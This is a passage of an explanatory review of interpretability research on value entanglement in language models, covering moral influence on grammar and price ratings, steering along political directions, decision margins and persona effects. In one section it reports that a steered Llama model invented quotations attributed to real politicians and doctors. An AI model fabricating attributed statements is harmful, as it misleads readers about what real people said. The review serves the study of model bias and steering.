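| GPT-5.4 | closed | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The grammar column uses people's moral ratings, while the 0.46 given earlier for Qwen2.5 7B uses the model's own.

Grammar ratings correlated with morality in many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but not in the recent closed ones. The exception among closed models was GPT-3.5, an older model with the highest correlation of any chat model. Some open models, such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS, came close to the human correlation of 0.05. A model's age and training therefore seem to matter more than whether its weights are public.

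Price ratings also followed morality in some closed models, but among recent ones this happened only in small versions such as GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (0.28). In the Gemma 3 family, the price correlation fell from 0.89 in the 4B model to 0.34 in the 12B model and 0.14 in the 27B model, while the grammar correlation stayed around 0.4. Size can't fully explain the pattern, because OLMo 3.1 32B also reached 0.89, and parameter count did not predict either kind of mixing across all the models.

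Knowledge of prices may be part of the explanation. In every model whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.8 with real prices, the correlation with morality was 0.14 or less. A model that represents the price of a Patek Philippe only vaguely may rely more on the rest of the sentence. But poor knowledge isn't enough to cause the problem, since GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with real prices and none with morality.

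Moral value influenced the models' ratings of grammar and price, but not the other way round. In every chat model, moral ratings correlated at 0.91 or higher with human ratings and hardly at all with grammar or price. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasise moral judgement more. The test sentences could also contribute, because their moral content is much stronger than their price content. The acts include mass murder and rescuing a child from a fire, while the watch or chair is incidental. Testing sentences about minor misdeeds and very expensive objects would show whether price can also influence moral ratings.

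### Other explanations for the ratings

Cho and colleagues tested tone, brand familiarity, how rare the sentences are, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text. They report that none of these explains the correlation between morality and price. Such factors might have lowered the price rating of an object in a cruel scene, since descriptions of cruelty are negative in tone, some of the sentences are unusual, and expensive brands may be less familiar to the model.

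They also argue that even if tone were the cause, the ratings would still be confused, because the tone of a scene doesn't affect what a watch costs. This is a fair defence of the finding, but the cause matters for fixing the problem, because a correction aimed at moral value could leave an effect of tone in place.

The wording of the price prompt is a more serious objection. The instruction was to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good". Both "value" and "good" have moral meanings, and the rating is of the sentence, not the object. Gemma 3 4B's price ratings correlated 0.89 with morality and 0.03 with price, so they look more like answers to a different question than distorted price estimates. Cho and colleagues found the effect with several wordings, though they concede that these may not cover most contexts in which people use the models. Asking for a price in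 dollars would be less ambiguous.

### Moral value inside the models

Evidence from the activations depends less on how a rating question is worded. Cho and colleagues built directions for grammar and price the same way as the moral direction. They contrasted sentences such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday" for grammar, and items such as a superyacht and an inflatable pool float for price.

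They then checked the directions on new material. The grammar direction separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. Projections on the price direction correlated with retail prices at 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.78 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.49 in Mistral Small 24B. Like the moral direction, these two directions did not track unrelated attributes.

When Cho and colleagues projected the first set of sentences onto the moral and grammar directions, the two projections correlated at up to 0.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. At the layer with the highest correlation, the asymmetry matched the one in the ratings: a sentence's position on the grammar direction depended on both its errors and its morality, while its position on the moral direction depended only on its morality.

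The results for price are less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and price projections had a correlation of 0.37 at an early layer but −0.80 at a middle one, where good acts lay toward the cheap end. The correlation also changed from positive to negative in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. Yet all three models gave higher price ratings when the act was good, so the geometry at a single layer doesn't predict the ratings. At the early layer in Qwen2.5 7B, the projection on the price direction hardly depended on the object's price. This may be because the activations come from the last token, and many of the sentences end with the act.

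Projections onto two directions can be correlated even when the directions are at a right angle. Suppose the moral direction is (1, 0), the grammar direction is (0, 1), and two sentences have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both projections are 1 for the first sentence and −1 for the second, so their correlation is 1, although the cosine between the directions is 0. The correlations in the experiment therefore show that moral content moves activations along the other directions, but they don't show by themselves that the directions overlap.

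Because outside researchers can't examine the activations of closed models, Cho and colleagues tested embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a whole text into one vector. Positions on the grammar direction correlated with morality at 0.68 and 0.59, but with human grammar ratings at only 0.14 and −0.09. Cho and colleagues take this as a hint that the chat models may also mix moral and grammatical value internally and correct for it before answering. The evidence is weak because embedding models are separate products. Developers train them mainly to match texts by meaning, which requires little representation of grammar.

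### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether moral information actually affects the other ratings, Cho and colleagues intervened while the model ran. Ordinary ablation did not reliably change even the moral ratings. They therefore used "double ablation", which subtracts the component along the direction twice:

x → x − 2(x·v)v

This reverses the component instead of removing it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 2) becomes (−1.08, −3.44). Its projection on the good–bad direction changes from 3.4 to −3.4, while the activation's length stays the same.

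Reversing the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most effective layer. Reversing it at a middle layer also made grammar ratings more accurate. The results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, and ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change.

It is odd that reversing a source of error helps. Suppose a model's price rating is p + 4.9m, where p is the object's price and m is the morality of the act, both standardised and independent of each other. The rating's correlation with price is then 1/√(1 + 4.9²) = 0.20. Reversing all the moral information gives p − 4.9m, which favours objects in immoral scenes but correlates no better with price.

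The improvement makes sense if the direction carries only part of the moral information. If it accounts for 1.7 of the 4.9 units, removing it leaves 3.2 units and raises the correlation to only 0.30. Reversing it also offsets 1.7 units of the moral information stored elsewhere, which leaves 1.5 units and raises the correlation to 0.55.

The moral ratings fit this explanation. Double ablation lowered their correlation with human norms from 0.92 to 0.68 in Qwen2.5 7B, whereas a complete reversal would have made it negative. Cho and colleagues also mention that the model may represent morality redundantly, but they aren't certain why single ablation worked less well. The experiment is good evidence that moral information interferes with price ratings in these models, but it doesn't show that removing a single direction would stop the interference.

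### Is the word "good" to blame?

Cho and colleagues suspect the mixing has two causes. In ordinary text, people use "good" for deeds, sentences and objects, so a model that learns to predict text would represent different kinds of good things in overlapping ways. Training on rewards would then reinforce the overlap by making the model represent answers with similar rewards more similarly. They also suspect this overlap underlies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others.

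In the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, moral projections also correlated significantly with projections on the grammar and price directions. The mixing therefore does not require training on rewards. This supports the first cause and agrees with the conjecture, based on Nava and Wyart's work, that a broad contrast between good and bad forms in pretraining. Reward training may still make the mixing worse.

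The ambiguity of "good" also explains morality's influence on grammar ratings better than its influence on price ratings, because people talk about good grammar but don't usually call a watch good just because it costs a lot. In Qwen2.5 7B and several other models, however, morality influenced price ratings more than grammar ratings. Text may link wealth, status and respectability in ways that have little to do with the word "good". Researchers could test the ambiguity explanation directly by training a model on text that uses different words for the different senses of "good" and checking whether morality then influences the other ratings less.

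### Different concerns within morality

Models seem better at separating concerns within morality. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for five moral concerns from moral foundations theory, a psychological account. Christian and colleagues had studied the same five, which include care and authority, in reward models. Yu and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

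Yu and colleagues built each direction as the difference in means between short scenarios about one concern and scenarios about the others or about breaches of mere convention. They then projected Reddit posts onto the directions, giving the models only the text and not the moral concerns that people had labelled each post with. They measured how well each direction worked by how far the projections of posts with the matching label lay from those of the other posts.

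The directions separated the concerns in a way that agreed with the human labels. The base models already had this structure, and later training changed parts of it. Steering along the directions, or along combinations of sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions, shifted the models' moral judgements as expected, which suggests that the models use this information.

These results are compatible with value entanglement because the subtraction removes whatever the two kinds of wrong have in common. Suppose an act of cruelty has the activation g + c, where g is common to all moral wrongs and c is specific to care. An act of disobedience has the activation g + a, where a is specific to authority. Subtracting the second from the first cancels g and leaves c − a. A model can therefore have distinct directions for care and authority and still represent all wrongs with a large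 common component, which could influence its ratings of grammar or price.

Yu and colleagues treat the separate directions as support for the view in psychology that morality has several foundations, against the view that it all comes down to harm. The same point limits this support, because contrasting the concerns with each other removes much of what a single common factor would explain. The evidence they review suggests that people's moral concerns also overlap but remain distinguishable, so some overlap in a model isn't a bias by human standards.

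### From the typical case toward the ideal one

Values can also influence a model's judgement of what is normal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Value Biases* that a model asked for a typical example tends to give one that is shifted from the average toward the ideal. They extended the work to more concepts and models in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025).

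In one experiment, researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the hours that 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each number. The hours averaged about 45. When asked for the average, the model gave roughly the right answer. But when asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 if more hours earned better grades and 36.5 if fewer hours did. The researchers repeated the test with six ranges of numbers, and the answers were higher in every range when high numbers were good. When the numbers averaged 245, for example, the answers were 261 if high numbers were good and 241 if low numbers were.

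For existing concepts, such as hours of television watched a day, the study asked GPT-4 separately for the average, the ideal and a sample value. In 304 of 444 cases (68%), the sample was on the ideal side of the average. The study also compared base and chat versions of Llama models.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
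| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

The share was above 50% in every base model, though not significantly so in the smallest, and it was higher in every chat version. If this drift and value entanglement have a common cause, the table supports the idea that pretraining starts the problem and later training adds to it. But the chat versions went through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

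These percentages may overstate the influence of values, because many everyday quantities have a long upper tail. If nine people tell 2 lies a week and one tells 42, the average is 6, but nine of the ten people are below it. When the ideal is also below the average, a model that sampled accurately from the real distribution would usually give a number on the same side of the average as the ideal. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because the hours followed a symmetric distribution and only the grades changed.

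*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests another possible explanation, because it finds that post-training causes models to sample poorly. A model that can't sample properly might keep returning the same few numbers. This could exaggerate the drift in chat models, but it doesn't explain why the numbers would move when the grades are reversed, or why base models drift too.

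The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 rated how typical an example is. For eight concepts, such as a high-school teacher or a grandmother, it rated how average, how ideal and how good an example each of several short descriptions was. In 39 of 46 cases, its rating for "good example" differed from its rating for "average" in the direction of the ideal. "Good example" is ambiguous in the same way as "good", but the researchers also asked how "prototypical" and how "paradigmatic" each example was, and the ratings for all three terms agreed closely.

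People also drift toward the ideal. In an earlier study by Bear and colleagues, on which the glubbing experiment was based, the first number that came to participants' minds moved toward the better grades. So the drift is not necessarily a bias by the standard of human behaviour, unlike a lower grammar score for a sentence about a cruel act. Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that the models' ideals often differ from people's, but part of their evidence comes from GPT-4 answering most questions with a number near 3, including how many calories people eat in a day.

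The drift can be a bias by the standard of accuracy even if people share it. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms. In 26 cases, the estimate was shifted from the model's own stated average toward the ideal recovery time, which was usually shorter. Some of this shift could again reflect a long upper tail, since a few patients take much longer to recover than the rest. But a hospital that used such estimates to plan its beds would tend to have too few. Telling the model to avoid the bias may not be enough. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, reports that prompts meant to correct the drift left some of it in place.

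## How can a small shift inside a model reverse its answer?

A small shift inside a model may change a rating too little to matter, but it can reverse a yes-or-no answer by moving the case across a threshold. The size of the shift needed depends on how close the case was to the threshold and how directly the shift points toward it. Simple geometry gives a first estimate of that size, which holds in some experiments on language models and fails in others.

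### The decision margin

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the last activation, h, with a vector u for that token. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write this step as

P(token) ∝ exp(u·h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the question is whether to answer "yes" or "no", dividing one probability by the other cancels everything that depends on the other tokens:

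log [P(yes) / P(no)] = (u_yes − u_no)·h

This quantity is the log-odds of "yes". A probe or another classifier may add a constant b, so the general form is w·h + b, where w is a vector of weights. The log-odds are positive when "yes" is more likely and negative when "no" is. The decision margin is the distance of the log-odds from zero.

Adding αv to h, where v has length one, changes the log-odds by

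α(w·v) = α‖w‖ cos θ

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and v. The answer reverses when this change exceeds the margin and has the opposite sign.

For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, so the log-odds of "yes" are log(0.60/0.40), or 0.405. If w has length 2 and its cosine with some concept direction is 0.3, each unit of shift along that direction away from "yes" lowers the log-odds by 0.6, so a shift of 0.68 reverses the answer. For an activation of length 10, that is 6.8% of its length. The table repeats this calculation for other cases.

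| Probability of "yes" | Margin | Shift that reverses the answer | Share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.88 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 77% |

Whether a shift reverses the answer depends on its angle to w as well as on the margin. A shift directly against w would reverse the case at 0.60 after only 0.20 units. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with w, so a shift along it would have to be about 13 units long, which is longer than the activation itself. Small shifts in almost every direction therefore leave the answer unchanged. The exceptions are directions that overlap more with w. The direction for a social group may be one of these if the decision depends on how "good" someone seems.

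The effect of a shift also depends on how the system chooses its answer. A shift of one unit against "yes" lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.45. A system that always gives the more likely answer would switch from "yes" to "no", while one that samples its answers would say "yes" 45 times in 100 instead of 60.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether steering really changes the log-odds in proportion to its strength. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were something it would say, using sets of 1,000 questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. Before each question, they gave the model up to 128 example answers that matched the trait, and they also steered it along a direction for the trait. They modelled the log-odds of a matching answer as

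am + b + cN^k

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, c and k are constants fitted to the data. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The formula describes averages over many questions, though, and individual answers may follow it less closely.

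In this formula, the effects of the prompt and steering add, so a prompt can bring a model close to the threshold without crossing it. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and steering adds 1. Steering alone raises the probability of a matching answer from 2% to 5%. But if the examples in the prompt have already added 3.5, the same steering raises it from 38% to 62%.

### From one case to many

A shift too small to matter in most individual cases can still change many decisions, because some cases are always near the cut-off. Suppose a model's scores for applicants follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and everyone above a cut-off is accepted. If a bias raises every score in one group by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of that group accepted rises from 50% to 54% at one cut-off, and from 10% to 11.9% at a stricter one.

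The shift changes the decision for fewer people under the strict cut-off, 19 in 1,000 instead of 40, but the relative change is larger. The group's acceptance rate rises by 19% of its previous value, compared with 8% under the lenient cut-off. At a cut-off that accepts only 1%, the same shift raises the rate by about 30%. The bell curve falls steeply in its tail, so many people are just below a strict cut-off compared with the few above it.

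The same bias can therefore look minor or serious depending on how one reports it. The average scores differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is easy to dismiss. The ratio of acceptance rates is most unequal under a strict cut-off, while the gap in percentage points is largest when the acceptance rate is near 50%. Scores in actual hiring or admissions may not follow a bell curve, but the number of reversed decisions still depends on how many cases are close enough to the cut-off for the shift to move them across it.

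### Spillover from one axis to another

Spillover occurs when a shift along one concept's direction changes a judgement about another concept. The cosine between the two directions predicts its size. Let u and v be two semantic axes of length one. Steering by α along u changes the projection on v by α(u·v), which is α times their cosine. If a rating depends on the activation only through its projection on v, with weight s, then steering along v changes the rating's log-odds by αs, and steering along u changes them by

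αs cos(u, v)

With a cosine of 0.2, the spillover is a fifth of the effect of steering along v itself. It is equally large but in the opposite direction when the cosine is −0.2, and zero when the two directions are at right angles. In the earlier example of the two towns, the cosine was 0.6, so moving one unit toward town A raised the good–bad projection by 0.6.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested this prediction with 360 words and 32 axes. For instance, they asked a model whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". They then steered the activations for "piano" along another axis, such as beautiful–ugly, by a third of their length, and measured how much the probability of "soft" changed. They steered only at the word, not at the token where the model gives its answer, so the steering could affect the answer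 only by changing how the model represented the word.

The cosine between two axes strongly predicted the direction and size of the spillover in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, with similar results in two Qwen3 models. In the 70B model, the spillovers were much smaller, but the intended effects of steering were also about ten times weaker, so the smaller spillovers don't mean that it separates the concepts better. Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the difference to a general resistance to steering.

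An earlier experiment on models' initial token embeddings gives an idea of the size of these effects. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found many cosines between 0.1 and 0.3 in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, steering one axis changed ratings on the axes most closely aligned with it by about 10 percentage points on average.

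The cosines predict the spillovers only approximately. When Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with political personas, the cosines correlated with the spillovers at 0.59 under the liberal prompt and 0.74 under the conservative one, so they account for roughly a third to a half of the variation in spillover. Some of the rest probably arises because a rating depends on more than one direction, while the derivation assumes it depends on only one.

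Much of the spillover reflects associations that people share, so it is not always a sign of bias. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the model with a survey of 1,750 Americans and found that when two axes had a high cosine, people's ratings on the corresponding scales were also correlated. The earlier paper found that a transformation meant to remove such overlaps made the positions of words agree about 20% less with human ratings. The shared associations could still be biases by a moral standard.

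### Political directions

Kim and colleagues looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three open chat models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They prompted each model to write statements as if it were each of 552 American lawmakers, and recorded the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step. For each head, they fitted a linear probe to predict the lawmaker's position on DW-NOMINATE, a scale based on voting records. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real positions of lawmakers left out of the fitting. Probes fitted only to lawmakers also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.80.

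Kim and colleagues then added multiples of the probe directions to the attention heads while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each text, after its ratings had been checked against those of ten people. When at least 64 heads were steered, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The directions therefore influenced the slant but were far from determining it. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science, where Kim and colleagues suggest that the range of opinions is narrower.

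A single left–right direction also combines positions that don't always go together. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which is usually described as far right but supports some left-leaning economic policies. They built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In Llama 3 8B, statements favouring free markets, which they class as right-leaning, partly overlapped with statements favouring civil liberty, which they class as left-leaning. Steering such a model to the right along a single axis to change its position on taxes could therefore also change its position on civil liberty.

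### Steering toward a party

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used a larger dataset, 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. When asked directly, the model identified the author's party 64.4% of the time. A probe on the activations at layer 18 of 32 did much better, with an AUC of 0.945. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance. The difference between the two parties' average activations reached an AUC of only 0.715.

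Tam concludes from this gap that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, but the gap may have another cause, because the probe also uses a single direction. Suppose the first number in an activation is s + n and the second is n, where s is the author's party and n is something unrelated, such as how formal the tweet is. The parties differ on average only in the first number, so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0). Projecting onto it gives s + n, so n can obscure the party. A probe can use the direction (1, −1), which subtracts n and leaves exactly s.

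The example also shows why the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. A real change of party would move the activation along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which represents formality.

Tam shifted the model's activations along the probe direction by 15% to 30% of their length while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. Some completions changed as expected. After a shift to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be more equitable. After a shift to the right, it called the proposal "a nightmare for taxpayers".

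Other completions did not fit the party Tam had steered the model toward. When the prompt was about repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law that Republicans tried to repeal, the model produced arguments against repeal whichever way it was steered. When the prompt was about adding judges to the Supreme Court, an idea supported mostly by Democrats, steering left produced a warning of a "grave threat" to democracy. Steering right produced text that called the idea a power grab by Trump, but then said that a law expanding the court to 13 judges would be constitutional. Tam gives examples of recurring patterns but no success rate for the 150 prompts, so it is unclear how common such mismatches were.

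The direction may partly reflect the topics each party discusses and the people it quotes. Using a sparse autoencoder, Tam found features that responded almost exclusively to one party's tweets, such as Democratic tweets about voting rights. A shift along such a direction could give the model's answer a party's topics and style without changing the answer to match the party's position on the question.

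Fabricated quotations were a more serious problem. The right-steered completion about Medicare for All attributed a specific estimate of tax increases to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and the left-steered one about the Supreme Court attributed its warning to Barack Obama. Other completions invented statements by well-known doctors. Tam could not trace these statements to the people named. The invented sources often matched the party the model was steered toward, which could make them more believable. Ablating the direction also produced a false, dated byline, so steering isn't the only cause of fabrication.

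Ablation did not reliably make the model neutral either. The completion about Senator Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the one about repealing Obamacare still leaned left, with a warning about a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the model may have a general leftward lean outside the ablated direction, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed. But the ablated completion about Medicare for All contained a conservative argument, that the policy was a step back for patient care.

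Another possible reason is that ablation sets the projection to zero, which may not be halfway between the parties. In the earlier good–bad example, the threshold was 3.9, so an activation with a projection of zero was clearly on the "bad" side.

Steering also affected some prompts with no explicit political content. When the prompt asked for the best places to move to, the left-steered model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while the right-steered one suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Tam reports no political effect on recommendations for cars or home energy. All these results come from one model, and larger ones may respond less, as Llama 3.1 70B did in the spillover experiment.

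### Where the linear account fails

The formula for the decision margin is exact only at the last step, where the model turns its final activation into token scores. At an earlier layer, w has to summarise how all the later layers transform a small change, which can vary between inputs. A direction may also be easy to read at a layer where changing it has no effect. In Llama 2 7B, Kim and colleagues could predict political slant from attention heads in both the earlier and the later layers. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.54 when they steered only layers 1 to 21, and −0.02 when they steered only layers 22 to 32.

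Later layers may undo a shift. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that activations lie in separate basins and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them. If so, a small shift has almost no effect unless it moves the activation into another basin. The ring of weekdays described earlier behaved this way. The linear formula would then overestimate the effect of most small shifts and underestimate the effect of the few that cross into another basin.

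A shift can also be hard to see in the model's probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 99% only to 99.6%. In Qwen3 1.7B, Kozlowski and Boutyline found many pairs of axes with apparently no spillover, because the model's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. When they measured the change in log-odds instead, this cluster of zero effects disappeared. A bias test that records only answers or probabilities could miss a shift that would matter once another influence brought the case closer to the threshold.

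Bigelow and colleagues found that the log-odds stopped following the formula when steering was too strong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent at strengths beyond 30 in either direction, and some just repeated one phrase. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to activations leaving the region that the model encountered in training, so that the remaining layers can no longer process them reliably.

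If that region is curved, even a moderate shift in a straight line can leave it. Suppose the natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, 0.71 from the centre. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem in a model's predictions about numbers drawn from a distribution. Steering in a straight line toward a different mean produced predictions that no longer resembled the intended distribution, while steering along the curve of natural activations kept them much closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reports that steering along the curve produced more natural outputs.

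It is less clear how curved the space is for value-laden concepts. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) studied activations for concepts such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They compared the shortest path through the region of natural activations with the straight-line distance between the same points. The ratio of the two is 1 if the path is straight and about 1.11 if it is a quarter of a circle. The ratios they measured often differed substantially from 1, which they interpret as evidence against a linear space.

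This evidence is weaker than it seems. Raval and colleagues measured the straight-line distance after a neural network had compressed the activations, so even a flat space would give a ratio above 1 if the network had shrunk it. Their method also lengthens paths where the networks they trained give different estimates of the region's shape. However, they found that steering along a curve worked better than a linear method on several traits in two small models, which is more direct evidence that the curvature matters.

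### How do these shifts compare with natural ones?

A shift like Tam's, of 15–30% of an activation's length, isn't small compared with the one in the worked example. With the same weights and angle, it would change the log-odds by 0.9 to 1.8. That would reverse answers with probabilities of up to 0.71 for a 15% shift and up to 0.86 for a 30% shift. Whether a similar reversal could happen in ordinary use also depends on how far activations move when only the input changes.

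Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied a Qwen model that changed verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model that translated English into Spanish. They gave each model example pairs that were either correct or shuffled. In a shuffled set, "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat". They then measured how far the last token's activation at one layer moved between the two versions, and compared this with a steering vector that made the model do the task despite the shuffled examples.

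| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Typical shift caused by the input | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of the full steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect after scaling it to the natural shift | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effects are percentages of the effect Shih and colleagues got by inserting the activations from the correct prompt at every layer from that point on. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural shifts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size. For Qwen, this matches the linear account, which predicts 54% divided by 77, or 0.7%. For Llama, the linear account predicts about 3%, nearly twice the measured effect, so scaling down the vector reduced its effect more than proportionally.

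Inserting the natural activation at only one layer also did almost nothing. When the input changes, the activations differ at many layers and tokens, and these differences can act together. A single edit has to be much larger to have the same effect, so we can't infer from its size how far a natural input would have to shift the model's activations. A very large edit may also work for the wrong reason. In Qwen, several other directions of the same length, including one for a different task, changed the answers at least as much as the intended one.

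Shifting an activation by no more than the usual difference between two values can have a large effect when the model relies on that activation. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One part of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers shifted the activation by the average difference between this part's two values and left the written text unchanged. The models then continued from the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. A biased value judgement could have this much influence if a model stored it in one place and later steps depended on it, but the experiment didn't involve values.

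Tam's data allow a rough estimate of the natural shift for political directions. The average Republican and Democratic tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart along the probe direction. If an activation's length were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a standard deviation along any direction would be about 1/64 of the length, or 1.6%. The party averages would then be about 3% of the length apart, and Tam's shifts would be five to ten times as large. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true ratio could be quite different.

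In the worked example, a shift of 3% changes the log-odds by 0.18, which is enough to reverse a "yes" only if its probability was below 0.545. If the log-odds of many cases were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.8, the same change would be a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the amount that raised acceptance from 50% to 54%. By this estimate, inputs that move activations along a political direction could plausibly reverse a few close decisions in every hundred. The reversals in the steering experiments would need much larger shifts because the model was further from the threshold.

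## What moves the concept space in ordinary use?

The estimate for political inputs assumed that the directions stay fixed and only the activation changes, but in ordinary use both can change. A sentence in a conservative style moves the activation along the liberal–conservative axis. An instruction to answer as a conservative can also change the angle between that axis and the good–bad axis, so the same movement then has a different effect on every judgement that depends on "good". Personas, the wording and language of a prompt, and further training can all cause such changes.

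### Moving a point or turning an axis

Suppose the first number in an activation represents politics and the second represents evaluation, so that the good–bad direction is (0, 1). Without any instruction, the activation for "liberal" is (2, 3) and the one for "conservative" is (0, 3). Their difference, the liberal–conservative axis, is (2, 0), which is at a right angle to the good–bad direction.

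Now suppose an instruction adds the same vector, (1, −2), to every activation. The two words move to (3, 1) and (1, 1). Both are closer to "bad" than before, but their difference is still (2, 0). In general, (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b, so a constant shift can change decisions without changing the cosine between any two axes.

Another instruction might move "liberal" to (2, 3.4) and "conservative" to (0, 2.6). The axis between them is then (2, 0.8), and its cosine with good–bad rises from 0 to 0.37. A developer could correct a classifier for a constant shift by moving its threshold, but a turn in the axis changes the size of the spillover from politics to evaluation, and possibly its sign. A measurement taken without the instruction then no longer applies.

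In a deep network, adding a single vector at an early layer can rotate the axes in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear.

### Political personas

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether a persona does more than add a vector to an otherwise fixed space. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one of four system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation). One read "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", one was its conservative Republican counterpart, one asked the model to respond as a helpful AI assistant, and one was empty.

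Under each system prompt, Kozlowski and colleagues placed common English words in five short prompts, such as one asking what comes to mind on hearing the word. They averaged the activations at the last token to give each of 9,493 words a position. They also rebuilt all 33 semantic axes under each system prompt to compare the angles between them.

With the empty prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). The assistant prompt produced a weak link between "liberal" and "good" (0.21). This link was stronger under the liberal persona (0.75) and reversed under the conservative persona, where words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

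The cosines between the axes changed too.

| Poles compared | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "liberal" and "us" (versus "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| "liberal" and "good" | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| "liberal" and "strong" | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| "hard" (versus "soft") and "good" | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| "hard" and "strong" | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| "hard" and "conservative" | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The largest changes concern the two political camps, as research on partisan feeling would predict. But the personas also changed relations that the system prompts don't mention, such as that between "hard" and "good". "Collective" aligned with "good" at 0.29 under the liberal persona but was nearly at a right angle to "good" under the conservative persona. A constant shift at the layer where Kozlowski and colleagues measured the axes could not have produced these changes.

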